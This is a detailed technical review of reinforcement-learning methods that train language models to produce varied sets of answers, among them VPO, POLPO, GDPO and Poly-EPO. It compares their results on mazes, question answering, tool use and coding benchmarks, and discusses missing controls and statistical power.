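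Having to write three routes in one output may also have limited VPO's score. This format lowered the untrained model's best score with 30 routes from 0.714 to 0.334, possibly because a 4-billion-parameter model struggles to plan three routes at once. VPO training raised the score only to 0.593. On MuSiQue, by contrast, asking for three answers raised the untrained model's best score with 30 answers from 0.423 to 0.506.

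Checking a route takes a computer almost no time, so drawing 30 or even 300 from the untrained model is a realistic alternative. It would be less attractive if each check were slow or expensive, and VPO is clearly better with three or five attempts. On each of the other three tasks, the best of 30 untrained answers scores lower than the best of three from GRPO, max@k or VPO. The untrained models might catch up if they drew hundreds of answers, as the larger circuit-design model did, but the experiments on these tasks stopped at 30.

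### When only one answer counts

VPO somewhat lowers the quality of individual answers. In the retrained MuSiQue models, a single answer scored 0.735 on average after GRPO and about 0.66 after VPO. In the maze, GRPO and max@k both beat VPO when the user took one route, and on ToolRL max@k led with one or two answers.

The loss occurs because VPO's reward does not penalize a poor second or third answer. An answer meant for unusual weightings may also score badly under w*. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues list this as a limitation and recommend VPO only for systems that will search through several answers.

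With two or three answers, the ranking depends on how they are drawn. The tables above use random draws from the pool of 30. Three random VPO answers almost never come from the same rollout, so the calculation breaks up the sets that the model was trained to write. In practice, a user would run the model once and get the complete set.

The team also calculated scores with the rollouts kept whole. In the maze, VPO then leads with two or more routes, except that it trails max@k at three when the draws are random. On ToolRL, the gap between VPO and max@k with three answers shrinks from 0.043 to at most 0.011. The three-answer comparison on MuSiQue, where max@k leads, may therefore also understate what a user would get from a single VPO rollout.

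### Competitive programming

The largest test used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model for writing code. The team trained one copy with GRPO and another with VPO, each for a single pass through 24,269 programming problems. They tested both on 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from programming contests. The test problems date from August 2024 to February 2025, later than any LiveCodeBench problems used in training.

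Each test case is a reward component. The target weighting w* gives every test equal weight, so a program's score under it is the fraction of tests it passes. The team sampled 30 programs per problem from each model and measured both pass@k, which ignores partial success, and best@k, which gives credit for it.

GRPO scores higher than VPO on pass@1, but VPO overtakes it on pass@k as the number of programs grows. VPO leads on best@k throughout, and its lead widens with more programs. For most purposes pass@k matters more, since a program that passes 28 of 32 tests is still broken, but a search system can make use of such a program by repairing it.

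Code is the setting closest to real use, and VPO overtakes GRPO there on pass@k, which is good evidence that its variety leads to complete solutions as well as partial ones. But the comparison includes only those two methods. Since max@k achieved much of VPO's gain in the maze and on MuSiQue, and all of it on ToolRL, it could plausibly do the same for code. The compute required may explain why max@k was omitted. Training the GRPO and VPO models took about 785 GPU-hours, more than twice as much as all 24 training runs in the main comparison on the four smaller tasks.

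### Evolutionary search on hard problems

VPO is mainly meant to supply candidates for systems like AlphaEvolve, so the team also ran both programming models in OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind. The search ran for 200 iterations with three candidates per iteration, or about 600 programs for each problem.

The team ran this search on the 50 hardest held-out problems and reports results for 32 of them. GRPO's progress levelled off early, while VPO kept finding new solutions over the 200 iterations. Taken at face value, this is the strongest argument for VPO, because it means the benefit grows as the search becomes more capable.

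VPO was already ahead before the search began, however. The paper originally said that neither model had passed any tests on the 32 problems in 30 samples, and concluded that VPO had solved problems that were out of reach for both. According to the November revision, VPO's best program in 30 samples (best@30) passed 44% of the tests on the hard problems on average, compared with 26% for GRPO's.

VPO's higher final score is therefore partly due to its higher starting score. The shapes of the two curves are more informative, because a higher starting score alone does not explain why one model keeps improving and the other stops. It could explain part of that difference, though, since a program that passes nearly half the tests gives the search more to build on than one that passes a quarter. The 18 unreported problems could make VPO's advantage larger or smaller.

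Starting both models from the same set of programs and measuring only what each adds could separate these effects. Repeating the search is practical because it took about 64 GPU-hours for both models, less than a tenth of the compute used to train them.

### No independent replication so far

As of early December 2026, nobody outside the original team appears to have published a replication of these results or an application of VPO to a new task. Other researchers have noticed the method. GX-Chen and colleagues call the choice of reward distribution for Pareto diversity a promising direction for future research but do not explore it, and *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* cites VPO.

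*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (November 2026) introduces POLPO, which, like VPO, trains models on the separate results of a program's tests. Its experiments use three collections of coding problems, MBPP, APPS and AceCode, and its baselines include GRPO and GDPO, a version of GRPO that rescales each reward component separately. The listed baselines don't include VPO, so the paper doesn't provide an outside comparison.

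## Does the gain come from the reward vector or from something else?

VPO differs from GRPO in more than its use of the reward vector. The model writes three answers per rollout, the prompt asks for different answers, the output can be longer, and the evaluator scores three times as many answers during training. Any of these could explain part of VPO's higher best@k. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained several control models that keep some of these features and drop others. The controls make a few explanations unlikely, but they don't include the most informative one, a model that writes three answers per rollout and receives as its reward the score of the best answer under the fixed target weighting, w*.

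The table shows the best score among 30 answers under w*.

| Training | Answers per rollout | Weighting in training | Maze | MuSiQue | EUREQA | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | w* | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.236 | 0.925 |
| Random-w GRPO | 1 | Random | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.237 | 0.907 |
| MaxRL | 1 | w* | 0.464 | 0.776 | 0.237 | 0.846 |
| Multi-RLVR | 3 | w* | 0.436 | 0.633 | 0.267 | 0.905 |
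| VPO | 3 | Random | 0.593 | 0.832 | 0.279 | 0.952 |

### Random weightings with single answers

Random-w GRPO gives each training example a random weighting of the rewards, leaves that weighting out of the model's input, and rewards one answer at a time. It scores almost exactly the same as GRPO on three tasks and slightly lower on ToolRL. The theory predicts this, because varying the answers brings no extra reward when the model's input doesn't include the weighting.

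The result also rules out the possibility that VPO leads on MuSiQue because random weightings give the text of the answer less weight on average than the target weighting does. If that shift alone helped, Random-w GRPO would benefit too, but its best text score among 30 answers was 0.445, compared with 0.447 for GRPO.

MaxRL keeps single answers and the target weighting but divides each rollout's advantage by the group's average score instead of its standard deviation, which gives more influence to prompts on which the model scores badly. This change raised the score by 0.048 on MuSiQue, a little under half of VPO's lead over GRPO, and by 0.032 in the maze. It made no difference on EUREQA and lowered the score on ToolRL.

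### Three answers with a fixed weighting

Multi-RLVR adapts Puri and colleagues' method to graded scores. It uses the same prompt and length limit as VPO, and the model also writes three answers per rollout, but the reward is the sum of the answers' scores under w*. If the prompt's request for different answers were enough to explain VPO's gain, Multi-RLVR should do as well as VPO.

On EUREQA it nearly does, gaining 0.031 over GRPO compared with VPO's 0.043. The difference of 0.012 is less than the standard deviation of 0.017 reported for VPO's score in a later experiment on the same task. Length may also matter, because the token limit on EUREQA is 512 for a single answer and 2,048 for a set of three, which gives the multi-answer models more room per answer. On the other three tasks, the limit for a set is only twice the limit for one answer.

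On MuSiQue, by contrast, Multi-RLVR scores far below GRPO, probably in part because it adds up the scores of all the answers in a rollout. Before adding them, it discards any answer with the same reward vector as an earlier one, so three copies of a perfect answer earn 1, while three half-right answers with different reward vectors earn 1.5. VPO would rank the rollout with the perfect answer higher, because it counts only the best answer under each weighting.

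The final Multi-RLVR model's answers on MuSiQue fit this explanation. They were much worse than VPO's but more varied, with an average distance between reward vectors of 0.814, compared with 0.587 for VPO. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead attribute Multi-RLVR's weakness to a collapse in reward-space diversity during training. That fits the maze results better than the MuSiQue results, since the final distance in the maze was 0.187 for Multi-RLVR and 1.006 for VPO.

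Unlike VPO, Multi-RLVR adds up the scores instead of taking the best one, and it fixes the weighting. Only the second difference concerns the reward vector. In Puri and colleagues' original version, the reward counts correct answers, so the sum and the maximum are the same when a question has just one correct answer. With partial credit, they differ. Max@k takes the best score under w*, but it draws the answers independently, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward vector either.

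The missing control, which would reward the best of three answers under w*, might do well on MuSiQue. VPO's lead there seems to come mainly from trying several final texts for the same question. The control would encourage that too, and would put more weight on the text than VPO does. It would probably help less in the maze, where a route to the gold and a route to the diamonds can earn the same score under equal weights, so a set gains nothing by including both.

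Puri and colleagues ran a similar experiment on HotPotQA, another set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Each question had one right answer, but they removed some of the evidence, so the model often had to guess. Three separate samples from a model trained on single answers contained 0.17 correct answers on average. Asking the same model for three answers at once raised this to 0.23, and training on sets of three raised it to 0.27. More than half of the improvement came from changing the prompt, and none of the training used a reward vector.

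Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues do not report giving the multi-answer prompt to the GRPO-trained models, which would be the equivalent test for VPO. The prompt alone can't explain VPO's lead over Multi-RLVR, because both methods use it, but it might explain some of the lead over GRPO. It would be unlikely to help in the maze, where asking the untrained model for three routes made its results much worse.

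### More scoring and better normalisation

With eight rollouts per prompt, VPO's evaluator scores 24 answers and GRPO's scores eight. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested whether the extra answers matter by training single-answer models on MuSiQue with 24 rollouts per prompt. They included GDPO, which rescales each reward component separately, to test whether VPO's advantage came from stopping one component from dominating the updates.

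| Training on MuSiQue | Rollouts per prompt | Best of 3 under w* | Best of 3, averaged over random weightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 0.741 | 0.830 |
| GDPO | 8 | 0.737 | 0.832 |
| GRPO | 24 | 0.763 | 0.841 |
| GDPO | 24 | 0.765 | 0.850 |
| Random-w GRPO | 24 | 0.755 | 0.839 |
| VPO | 8 | 0.779 | 0.856 |

Normalisation makes little difference at eight rollouts. Extra rollouts matter more, closing well over half of the gap between GRPO and VPO and leaving VPO only 0.014 ahead of GDPO under w*. VPO's lead is 0.006 on the average over random weightings, which is the quantity it optimises.

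Leads this small are hard to trust on this task. GRPO and VPO with eight rollouts scored 0.711 and 0.742 in the main comparison, and both scores differ from those in this test by at least twice VPO's lead over GDPO. This test also stops at three answers, and VPO's advantage over GRPO on MuSiQue is more than three times as large with 30 answers as with three. GRPO gained very little from extra samples in the main experiment, so using 24 rollouts would have to make its answers much more varied for it to catch up at 30 answers. That is possible, but the published results don't test it.

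The comparison favours the baselines in one respect, the number of tokens they can generate per prompt. A single MuSiQue answer can take up to 512 tokens and a set of three up to 1,024, so 24 single-answer rollouts can use up to 12,288 tokens, compared with 8,192 for VPO's eight rollouts. With eight rollouts each, VPO's limit is twice GRPO's. Actual outputs may be shorter. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not equalise compute exactly.

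### Raising the temperature

An easier way to get varied answers is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often. The team trained new GRPO and VPO models on two tasks and drew 30 answers per prompt at each of four temperatures.

| Task | Training | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | GRPO | 0.767 | 0.774 | 0.781 | 0.788 |
| | VPO | 0.847 | 0.851 | 0.859 | 0.865 |
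| EUREQA | GRPO | 0.251 | 0.262 | 0.270 | 0.273 |
| | VPO | 0.285 | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.287 |

On MuSiQue, a higher temperature helps both models about equally, so the gap between them stays close to 0.08. GRPO at its best temperature still scores 0.059 below VPO at its worst temperature. The average score of a single answer barely changes for either model, so a developer who uses GRPO might as well raise the temperature.

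On EUREQA, by contrast, the gap shrinks from 0.034 to 0.014, which is less than the reported standard deviation of VPO's score (0.018). GRPO was also still improving at the highest temperature tested, 1.5. Given these results and Multi-RLVR's, a simpler method could plausibly match most of VPO's gain on EUREQA.

### How many weightings the reward needs

VPO normally averages its reward over K = 100 random weightings. The team retrained it on MuSiQue with fewer.

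| Score | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 16 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of one answer | 0.529 | 0.666 | 0.682 | 0.660 |
| Best of 3 | 0.622 | 0.769 | 0.775 | 0.764 |
| Best of 30 | 0.688 | 0.864 | 0.862 | 0.860 |

Four weightings work as well as 100, but one works much worse. With a single weighting, the algorithm scores all eight rollouts in a group by the same trade-off. In the customer example, if that weighting put 90% on accuracy, three copies of the accurate reply would earn 0.9, the same as a set with all three kinds of reply. The weighting for the next prompt might favour courtesy instead. The reward is still correct on average, but the signal to cover several trade-offs appears only across many steps.

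The K = 1 model had the same prompt, length limit and rule of counting only the best answer as the other three models. Its best-of-30 score is lower than GRPO's, so those features don't produce VPO's result by themselves. The team attributes the low score to noise in the reward. A fixed weighting has no such noise, so this experiment can't replace the missing control.

### A policy that receives the weighting

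A preference-conditioned policy is the obvious alternative for covering several trade-offs. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained a goal-conditioned version of GRPO in the maze. They added a list of weights to each prompt, such as one for the importance of collecting gold, and rewarded the model according to those weights. At test time they supplied either w* or a fresh random weighting for each sample.

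The policy did not respond to the weights. Its best route scored 0.205 under w* with either kind of prompt, whether chosen from three routes or six. VPO's best route scored 0.512 with three routes and 0.576 with six.

The preference-conditioned policy's score of 0.205 is too low to count as evidence against preference conditioning. With three routes, ordinary GRPO scored 0.432 and the untrained model 0.341. Random-w GRPO, which trains on random weightings without showing them to the model, scored 0.414, and a policy that merely ignored the weights in its prompt should do about as well. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a policy trained without seeing the weighting as its baseline for a lack of control.

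Judging by the maze's scoring rules, the policy probably often failed to reach the exit. A route that reaches the exit without touching lava scores at least 0.5 under equal weights, so if the policy always avoided lava, it reached the exit in at most 41% of mazes. Reaching the exit is essential under every weighting, so the policy had failed to learn a skill that doesn't depend on trade-offs.

The training set-up also gave the model little chance to learn what the weights meant. Each of the 1,000 mazes kept the same weighting throughout, so the model never trained on one maze under two weightings. Three passes through the mazes in batches of 128 come to only about 23 training steps, compared with 157 on MuSiQue and 600 on ToolRL. VPO trained for the same number of steps, but it did not have to learn how the weights should change a route.

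Putting the weighting in the prompt is a weak form of conditioning. In the LambdaMix experiments, a model with the weighting built into its parameters responded to it much more strongly than one given it in the prompt. Researchers are also still working out which weightings to train on. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) replaces the usual average over weightings with an adversarial distribution. One collapsed run with a basic method is weak evidence about how any of these alternatives would perform.

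Goal-conditioned GRPO did not collapse in the only other task where the team tried it, which used general-purpose prompts. Its best of 50 answers scored 0.767, compared with 0.779 for ordinary GRPO and 0.776 for VPO.

### When the components are too alike

That other task, UltraFeedback, is the one on which VPO failed to beat GRPO. Its prompts are general requests, and a reward model called ArmoRM scores each answer for overall quality, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The target weighting counts only the overall quality score.

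These five scores mostly rise and fall together. If they were identical, every weighting would rank the answers the same way, and covering different trade-offs would be pointless. The table gives the average Pearson correlation over all pairs of scores, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 for no linear relationship, and the best score among 16 answers under w*.

| Task | Correlation, VPO | Correlation, GRPO | Best of 16, VPO | Best of 16, GRPO |
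|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.593 | 0.432 |
| MuSiQue | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.820 | 0.724 |
| EUREQA | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.267 | 0.231 |
| ToolRL | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.951 | 0.924 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.767 | 0.772 |

On UltraFeedback, a single VPO answer scored 0.700 on average, the same as the untrained model's, while a single GRPO answer scored 0.741. When the best of 50 answers was taken, VPO almost matched GRPO, and Multi-RLVR, which ignores the reward vector, scored marginally higher than both, at 0.780.

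On UltraFeedback, the reward components are almost identical, so VPO's reward is close to the overall score of the best of its three answers. This makes UltraFeedback the closest thing to the missing control, and VPO showed no gain over GRPO there. The result supports the view that the reward vector matters elsewhere, but only modestly, because no method had much to gain. GRPO's score rose by just 0.038 between one answer and 50.

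ToolRL is an exception. VPO beats GRPO by 0.027 there, even though the reward components are also strongly correlated in VPO's answers. But max@k does just as well on ToolRL without a reward vector, so the gain may come only from training for the best of several answers. A high correlation would also explain why VPO's varied ToolRL answers did not improve its best score, since two reward vectors can be far apart simply because one answer scores much higher than the other on every component.

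The correlation is a crude guide to whether a task contains real trade-offs, because the team pooled answers to all prompts before calculating it. Suppose the model's two replies to an easy customer score (0.9, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.9) for accuracy and courtesy, and its two replies to a difficult one score (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3). For each customer, the more accurate reply is less courteous, so the correlation is −1. Across all four replies, the correlation is +0.8, because both scores are higher for the easy customer. In the maze, routes that miss the exit score zero on everything, which similarly raises the correlation and partly hides the conflict between gold and diamonds.

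A low correlation doesn't prove that the rewards conflict either. EUREQA has the lowest correlation in the table, but one answer can name all five people, places or works correctly, and VPO's gain there is among the smallest. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues measured the correlations after training, so the figures describe the trained models' answers and could not have been used to predict the gains. They call the pattern an observation because it rests on five tasks.

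Before training, a developer could run a better check by sampling a few dozen answers to each prompt from the starting model and counting how often the best answer changes with the weighting. If the same answer is nearly always best, VPO's random weightings are likely to have little effect.

### How many training runs would settle it

In the main comparison, the team trained each method once per task, so the results don't measure variation between training runs. The standard deviations in the temperature experiment don't measure it either, because each comes from a single trained model.

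Repeat runs on two tasks show how much models trained with the same method can differ. With 30 answers on EUREQA, two VPO models differed by 0.006 and two GRPO models by 0.015. The spread was wider on MuSiQue, where three VPO models with K = 100 spanned 0.028, close to VPO's lead over max@k, and two GRPO models differed by 0.039. These scores are comparable because, with 30 answers from a pool of 30, the result is the same whether or not the calculation keeps rollouts whole.

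*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, advises that one training run can support a claim about speed but not a claim that accuracy rose by two percentage points. By that standard, VPO's lead over GRPO on MuSiQue and in the maze is large enough to take seriously. Its leads over max@k on MuSiQue, over Multi-RLVR on EUREQA, and over GDPO with extra rollouts are not yet established.

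By a standard power calculation, the team would need roughly four runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.03 at the 5% significance level, if scores vary as much as they did across the three VPO runs on MuSiQue. It would need roughly 14 if they vary as much as they did across the two GRPO runs there. A MuSiQue run takes about 11 GPU-hours, so comparing two methods would take between 90 and 310 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 4,500 for the whole project. The missing control, with three answers per rollout and the best score under w*, would need about as much compute per run and would test the role of the reward vector more directly than any experiment so far.

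## Does a reward vector help without a diverse set, or diversity without a reward vector?

VPO keeps the reward components separate and rewards varied sets of answers, but a training method can do either without the other. GDPO and POLPO use the separate components to train a model towards one fully correct answer. Polychromic objectives, including Poly-EPO, reward a set for containing different kinds of answer but need only a single score for quality. Both approaches have beaten GRPO. POLPO's reported gains are in the quality of a single answer, while Poly-EPO's are mostly in the chance of success over many attempts.

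### Normalising each component separately

GRPO adds up the components before it compares the rollouts in a group, which can make different results look the same. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give an example with two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one rollout earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO's advantages are −1 and +1. If the other rollout earns both rewards, the advantages are still −1 and +1, because the standard deviation grows along with the gap. (The paper's own figures are smaller by a constant factor because it uses the sample standard deviation.)

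GDPO, or Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises each component within the group and only then takes the weighted sum:

A_i = Σ_k w_k × (r_ik − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k)

Here r_ik is rollout i's score on component k. With every weight set to 1, the better rollout now gets an advantage of 1 for earning one reward and 2 for earning both. A final normalisation across the whole batch of prompts stops the updates from growing as the developer adds components.

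Dividing each component by its own standard deviation also gives unusual results more influence. A pass is worth +1 when four of eight programs pass a test, but +2.65 when only one does.

This does not necessarily protect variety. In the first section's example, where the group held program A twice and B and C once each, GDPO with equal weights and rescaling produces the same advantages as GRPO: +1, +1, −1 and −1. B gains 1.73 as the only program to pass the third test but loses the same amount as the only one to fail the first.

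Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO has an advantage when three rollouts each earn exactly one of two rewards. GRPO gets no learning signal from such a group because the total rewards are equal. But each rollout's normalised scores on the two rewards are exact opposites, so under equal weights they cancel and GDPO gets no signal either.

In experiments, GDPO did better than GRPO on tool calling, mathematics with a length limit, and coding. It raised accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition by up to 6.3% for one small model and 2.3% for another. On the mathematics task, GRPO's correctness score began to fall after about 400 training steps, while GDPO's kept rising.

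The same team found that when one reward is much easier to get than another, the model tends to maximise the easy one, and changing the weights often doesn't prevent this. Giving the easy reward only when the harder one reached a threshold worked more reliably, for example by rewarding a short answer only if it is correct.

### Learning from Pareto comparisons

Developers usually turn a program's test results into one number using either an all-pass reward, which is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, or a pass-rate reward, which is the fraction of tests passed. The all-pass reward matches the final goal, but it gives programs A, B and C zero each, so the model learns nothing from a group containing only these three. The pass-rate reward gives them 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which ranks A above B even though B passes a test that A fails.

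*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* uses the same three reward vectors, (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), to introduce POLPO, or Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization. A dominates C, and no other pair has a clear winner. POLPO trains on that one comparison and takes no position on where B belongs. A training step works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers, usually eight, and the evaluator runs every test on each.
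2. The algorithm lists every pair in which one answer dominates the other.
3. It gives each answer a score, s = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), which is higher the more the current policy π favours answer y compared with the original model π_ref. The constant β sets the scale.
4. It converts the scores into a probability for every possible ranking of the group. An answer takes first place with probability proportional to e^s, another takes second place by the same rule from those left, and so on.
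5. It adds up the probabilities of all the rankings that agree with the listed pairs, and updates the model to increase the total.

Suppose the values of e^s are 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, so the model currently leans the wrong way. Three of the six possible rankings place A above C:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15 |
| A, C, B | 1/6 × 3/5 = 1/10 |
| B, A, C | 2/6 × 1/4 = 1/12 |
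| Total | 1/4 |

The total equals 1/(1 + 3), which depends only on A and C. In general it is

e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_C))

B's score cancels because B appears in no comparison. The update therefore raises A's probability relative to C's and does not directly affect B's, although B's may still shift because all the answers share the same network. With only one comparison, this is the same as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for training on pairs of better and worse answers.

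When a group contains several comparisons, POLPO computes their joint probability. If all the scores are equal, one answer beats two others with probability 1/3. Multiplying the two pairwise probabilities would give 1/4, because that treats the comparisons as independent even though they share an answer. Eight answers have 40,320 possible rankings, but the algorithm only works through the 256 possible subsets. In the coding experiments, this added less than 0.1% to training time.

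A group in which no answer dominates another produces no update, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. A group of only programs A and B wouldn't change the model, and nor would a group of only the accurate, courteous and balanced replies to a customer. POLPO doesn't penalise B for differing from A, but it also doesn't reward the model for writing both. Once the model finds a program that passes everything, that program dominates both A and B.

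### One failed test out of sixty

The clearest evidence for Pareto comparisons comes from FizzBuzz, a programming exercise. A correct program replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz", and leaves other numbers unchanged. The policy is a small table of probabilities, not a language model. It fills in three rules, each with a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three words, and the program applies the first rule that fits. Only two of the roughly 5.5 million possible programs are correct, and both check for multiples of 15 first. Each whole number from 1 to 60 is a test.

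The team repeated the task with the divisors 3 and 7, and 3 and 11, using five random seeds for each pair. In every run, POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program, after about 100,000 sampled programs on average. GRPO with the all-pass reward never did within the budget of 512,000 programs. GRPO with the pass rate as its reward reached 90% in three of five runs for 3 and 5, three for 3 and 7, and one for 3 and 11.

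Sparse reward explains the all-pass result. The policy gets no signal until it writes a correct program, and 512,000 draws from the starting policy would have only about a 17% chance of including one.

The pass-rate runs failed less obviously, and a developer who monitored only the average pass rate would have thought training was nearly complete. With divisors 3 and 11, the only number up to 60 that needs "FizzBuzz" is 33. After 153,600 programs, the policies trained on the pass rate passed 98.07% of tests on average but had only a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right, compared with 99.28% for POLPO.

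The order of the rules helps explain why the policy got stuck. A program that checks for 3 and then for 11 fails only on 33, so it passes 59 of the 60 tests. To fix it, the policy has to put a rule for 33 first and move the others down. A partial fix, with rules for 33 and 3 but no working rule for 11, gets 33 right but fails on 11, 22, 44 and 55. It passes 56 tests, so it ranks lower by pass rate. Neither program dominates the other, so POLPO does not learn to prefer the one that fails on 33.

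The team also kept POLPO's likelihood but ranked programs by pass rate. This version needed more samples than POLPO for the first two pairs of divisors and failed in two of five runs for 3 and 11, so the Pareto comparisons helped in addition to the change of training objective. However, the task is artificial, and its three-rule structure makes it easy to get stuck one test short of passing them all.

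### Code and instructions

POLPO's gains are smaller on real programming problems. MBPP is a set of short Python problems with three tests each. The table shows the percentage of its 500 test problems for which a model's single answer passed every test. Values are means and standard deviations over three seeds.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 62.4 |
| GRPO, all-pass | 41.5 ± 1.0 | 66.5 ± 0.3 |
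| GRPO, pass rate | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 66.6 ± 0.5 |
| GDPO | 36.5 ± 1.4 | 66.6 ± 0.5 |
| DPO on each Pareto pair | 39.7 ± 2.3 | 66.3 ± 0.8 |
| POLPO's likelihood, pass-rate ranking | 42.0 ± 1.9 | 67.4 ± 2.1 |
| POLPO | 44.7 ± 0.6 | 67.9 ± 0.8 |

With the smaller model, POLPO leads the better version of GRPO by 2.2 points, which is large compared with the variation between seeds. With the larger model, it leads by 1.3 points. The gap is wider in the average share of tests passed (75.5% for POLPO against 71.5% for the better GRPO version), which means much of that gain came from programs that still fail some tests.

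GDPO's results show that keeping the reward components separate is not enough by itself. GDPO treated each test as a component, and with the smaller model it did worse than GRPO. Feeding POLPO's Pareto comparisons into GRPO's usual update did not help either, scoring 40.5% and 66.2%. The team concludes that POLPO needs both the comparisons and the likelihood. However, that hybrid used GRPO's learning rate, and the pass-rate version of POLPO used POLPO's, so both might have come closer to the full method if they had been tuned separately.

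The other coding results come from one seed each. On the introductory problems in APPS, a larger collection, POLPO solved 25.9% of 1,000 test problems, compared with 24.3% for the best baseline. The team also trained the model on AceCode, a third collection, and tested it on two outside benchmarks, each with its original tests and a stricter set. POLPO had the highest score on three of the four test sets and tied with all-pass GRPO on the fourth. On the stricter version of HumanEval, it led by three problems out of 164.

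Instructions can also supply a reward vector, with one component for each requirement on content or format. On IFM5, a benchmark with up to five requirements per prompt, POLPO satisfied all of them for 61.3% of prompts, compared with 57.1% for GRPO with the pass rate as its reward. Training DPO on each Pareto pair did almost as well, at 61.0%, so the Pareto comparisons seem to matter much more here than the joint likelihood. On MulDimIF, another benchmark, POLPO scored 90.1% and pass-rate GRPO 89.1%, a gap no larger than GRPO's variation between seeds. Both benchmarks used three seeds.

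MathIF combines mathematics with instructions. When the model could reason before answering, POLPO answered correctly and followed every instruction in 33.8% of cases, compared with 30.7% for GRPO with the pass rate. Without reasoning, POLPO still scored higher on the combined measure (21.4%, against 20.2% for all-pass GRPO), but its mathematical accuracy was lower (26.9% against 31.4%).

### Rewarding different strategies

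Diversity bonuses approach the problem from the other side. They take one score for quality and add a separate measure of how much the answers differ. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the two for a whole set:

score of a set = average reward × diversity

Because a set's score is a product, it is zero if all the members fail, however varied they are. Every member gets the same advantage, so a failed attempt can become more likely if it adds variety to an otherwise successful set.

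The team tested the idea with Poly-PPO, a version of PPO, on games where an agent moves through rooms to follow instructions. Two attempts counted as different if they visited different sets of rooms. The algorithm repeatedly returned the game to an earlier position and tried several continuations from there, which requires a game that can restart from any position. Averaged over three seeds, Poly-PPO completed 80.2% of attempts at the Goto task, compared with 73.0% for REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, and 46.2% for PPO. On the four tasks for which the paper plots success over repeated attempts, Poly-PPO kept solving more game layouts until about 80 attempts, while the other methods levelled off at around 20.

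In another task, a model had to find triangles in a network it could not see directly. PPO produced 84 valid triangles, but only 48 were distinct. Poly-PPO produced 77, of which 76 were distinct.

Poly-EPO applies this objective to language models without returning to intermediate positions. It samples eight answers per prompt and forms smaller sets from them. An answer's advantage is the average advantage of the sets that contain it. A language model judge groups the answers by strategy, and a set's diversity is the number of groups it covers divided by its size.

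Orney and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and compared Poly-EPO with GRPO and with GRPO plus a diversity bonus. Each of the eight answers gets the full bonus if its strategy is unique, 43% of the bonus if one other answer shares its strategy, and no bonus if all eight share a strategy.

On the test problems, the untrained model began to overtake both versions of GRPO at as few as 32 attempts, while Poly-EPO kept more of the benefit of repeated sampling. During training, the number of successful strategies per problem began to fall after about 200 steps with plain GRPO, stayed roughly constant when the bonus was added to GRPO, and rose steadily with Poly-EPO.

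The same judge model that supplied the training signal also counted the strategies, so the counts may overstate the gain. Orney and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to exploit the judge. Two of their other results do not depend on the judge. Poly-EPO's answers to a problem diverged from one another earlier in the text than GRPO's did, and majority voting over them was at least as accurate as with GRPO, even though the votes were more spread out.

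Other diversity methods reward each answer separately. GX-Chen and colleagues describe one from Li and colleagues (2025), which multiplies an answer's reward by its average distance from the other answers in the group. The distance can come from a classifier that predicts whether two answers mean the same thing. A wrong answer still gets zero reward, so the bonus directly rewards only correct answers that are unusual.

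### When variety outranks accuracy

GX-Chen and colleagues, who developed ROSA, object that bonuses like these can give a varied but worse policy a higher score than a better one. Their simulations use two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong answer, C. Suppose the diversity measure counts any two different answers as fully distinct. Under Li and colleagues' rule, A earns its reward only when another answer differs from it, so a policy that gives A half the time and C half the time averages 0.25. A policy that gives A 99% of the time and C otherwise averages only about 0.01, even though it is wrong far less often.

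In this example, the best policy under the rule splits its answers evenly between A and B and is still fully correct. If A were the only correct answer, the best policy would be wrong half the time.

GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that ordinary policy-gradient training follows the wrong gradient for this objective, because it ignores how one answer's probability affects the bonuses of the others. This error may limit the damage, since ordinary training does not directly reinforce a wrong answer, which earns zero and so can never score above the group's average.

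Poly-EPO estimates the gradient of its set objective without this bias, so the objection applies to it more directly. With sets of four, a policy that always gives A scores 0.25, while one that gives A 75% of the time and C 25% scores 0.296. Even when B is available, the best policy includes some wrong answers. An even split between A and B scores 0.469, but giving C about 7% of the time and splitting the rest evenly scores 0.475. Hamid and colleagues' version instead sets diversity to zero when all the attempts in a set are alike, so a policy that always succeeds in the same way scores no better than one that always fails.

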